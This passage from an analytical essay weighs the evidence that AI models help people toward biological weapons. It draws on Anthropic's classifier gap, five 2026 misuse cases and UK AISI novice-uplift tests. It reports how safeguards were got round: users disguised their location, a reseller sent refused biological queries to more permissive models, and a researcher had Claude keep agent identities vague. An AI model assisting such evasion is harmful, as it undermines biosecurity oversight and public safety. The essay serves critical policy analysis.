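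Anthropic's own systems provided a second, accidental test. AI companies pay contractors to chat with a model and rate its answers, then train it on the ratings. The Next Web's article, cited earlier for Anthropic's corrected risk rating, reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not block dangerous exchanges in these chats from May 2025, when the company announced ASL-3, until April 2026. About 133 million exchanges went through in that period, and a later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

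A clean record over 133 million exchanges suggests a misuse rate below about one in 44 million exchanges, by the standard rule for an event that has not yet occurred. The record should be judged by how many of the users might have wanted a weapon, because a single person may produce thousands of exchanges. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 10,000 users and that one adult in a million would seriously pursue a weapon of mass murder. The chance that the group included even one such person is about 1%, so the review would have found nothing about 99% of the time, even if the model could have guided anyone in the group to a finished weapon.

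The people involved were also not a random sample of the public. They had taken a job that involved talking to the model, probably knew that others would read what they wrote, and had no reason to think the filters were off. The result is reassuring about the consequences of Anthropic's mistake but provides almost no evidence about uplift.

Anthropic had the most elaborate protections of any developer in 2025, yet they had a gap for eleven months. Anyone who credits the safeguards with the absence of attacks has to allow for such gaps, including some that companies may not have found.

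### The five cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with many of the scientific details.

| Research | Who was doing it | What Claude contributed | Did the classifiers stop it? |
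|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Scientists using a reseller's platform, for work at a military research institute | Later, editing of research documents | They blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | One researcher with a credible institution, over several weeks | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design | They confined the work to two weak models |
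| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A customer of a reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | No |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | A researcher in a state-supported programme, seeking painkillers and other medicines | Development of the catalogue and software | Largely not |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | A researcher in a national programme | Research help and progress reports | Largely not |

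All five cases involved people who had hidden where they were, because Anthropic does not offer its services in their countries. The first case also illustrates how little a ban achieves by itself. The reseller's operator was back within days of losing its accounts, and changed the platform so that biological questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

Anthropic did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and took the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats". The New York Times reported that Anthropic had withheld names partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. The word "possible" in the newspaper's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reflects this uncertainty, but the headline overstates the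 blocking, since the classifiers let most or all of the work through in three of the five cases.

Users' aims may stay uncertain because much of this research has a peaceful use. Knowledge of how a virus evades immunity can help someone weaken it for a vaccine or strengthen it. Anthropic added that a user who openly states a harmful purpose is probably not very sophisticated, and that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Its precedent was the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

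The evidence about the researchers' intent is mixed. The bird flu researcher used a disguised account, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. But anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve must use a disguise to reach Claude, whether they are working on a weapon or a painkiller. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, not for the biology. A researcher doing similar work in a country it serves would not have broken that rule and might have gone unnoticed, so the five cases partly reflect where Anthropic was looking.

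The company also searched 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these judgements, and it used the cases to argue for policies it already favoured, such as restricting advanced biological help to approved users and keeping records of conversations. Even so, a company acting purely for its own benefit would not choose to publish that its classifiers had passed dangerous-looking work.

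### Why skilled users are a different matter

Every person in these five cases seems to have been a working scientist. Amodei's forecast was about how many people could carry out an attack. Helping a virologist finish a grant application in an hour instead of a month does not change that number, even if the application is unwelcome.

Skilled users also have resources that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories, and Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Someone with practical training, colleagues and a laboratory can use a model to remove one bottleneck at a time, whereas a beginner has to overcome all of them. The September cases are therefore some evidence that models speed up dangerous research by experts. That is relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold,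 CB-2, but not to CB-1, which restates the 2023 warning.

The classifiers reflect the same division. Anthropic designed them to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential from novices, so specialists' work on new toxins passed through them "by design". The company stated that tests had clearly put its 2025 models, including Opus 4, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. In May 2025 Anthropic had been unsure only about novices, and by September 2026 it was unsure about experts too.

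The same report describes cyberattacks that might show what a fulfilled forecast of this type looks like. A politically motivated hacker and scattered criminals each attacked many victims in campaigns that, according to Anthropic, would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Amodei predicted a similar pattern for biology, but the biological cases do not show it.

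It is easier for AI to help a beginner with hacking than with biology, since a model can write a program, run it, see that it failed and try again within minutes, without anyone doing physical work. The report's cases on conventional weapons are closer to biology. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic found that the users in the four weapons design cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. In the recorded cases that involved physical work, AI mostly helped people who could already do that work.

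This comparison is limited because the published cases are the ones Anthropic considered most notable and novel, not a representative sample. That selection makes it significant that none involves a novice trying to reproduce a known biological weapon. But Anthropic's strongest classifiers target exactly this kind of misuse, and the company might not publish such a case while police were investigating.

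### What Britain's testers found about novices

AISI has tested the narrower question of how much models help people without training. In one experiment, non-experts used either a leading model or only the internet to write protocols for recovering a virus, a standard procedure in virology. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found on other computer-based tasks, so it is harder to dismiss either result as a product of one team's choice of questions.

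An odds ratio can make a gain sound bigger than it is. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would put the model group at about 20%, a fourfold uplift. If 30% did, the model group would reach 67%, only a 2.2-fold uplift.

AISI tested selected model-written protocols in a real laboratory and found them feasible. It also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. These results suggest that models help novices more than the Active Site trial indicated, but a success rate means little without the rate for novices who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of that group succeeded at cell culture. Novices who consulted the model more may also have been more persistent, and would have done better anyway.

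Several of AISI's other results fit the timing of the declarations. In mid-2025, models overtook experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, such as contamination in a dish. AISI thought this could significantly widen access to the kind of advice people otherwise get from a trained colleague. In 2023, Sandbrink had named such help as the crucial open question. But models that could find the right genetic sequences online still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA, because they failed at steps such as putting the pieces in order. Models from the same period also gave the Active Site novices bad advice on DNA assembly.

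AISI is more independent than the companies because it has no product to sell or declaration to defend. However, it depends on them for access to some models, and it cautioned that its tests do not capture everything that determines a model's effect in the real world. Its findings strengthen the case that by the end of 2025 models could supply novices with much of the knowledge they lacked, but they add little to the Active Site trial's evidence on laboratory work.

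McCallum's speech came ten months later, when models were considerably stronger. He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). CNN reported his concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments did not put effective guardrails around the technology. This closely matches Amodei's forecast of July 2023, which had the same kind of attacker and the same condition. But McCallum was speaking more than two months after Amodei's window had closed, and he still described this uplift as something that might happen. His new AI Threat Assessment Centre brings MI5 together with AISI and other agencies, according to EconoTimes, so its staff should be able to compare what models can do in tests with what suspects are trying to do. No company or academic team has been able to make that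 comparison.
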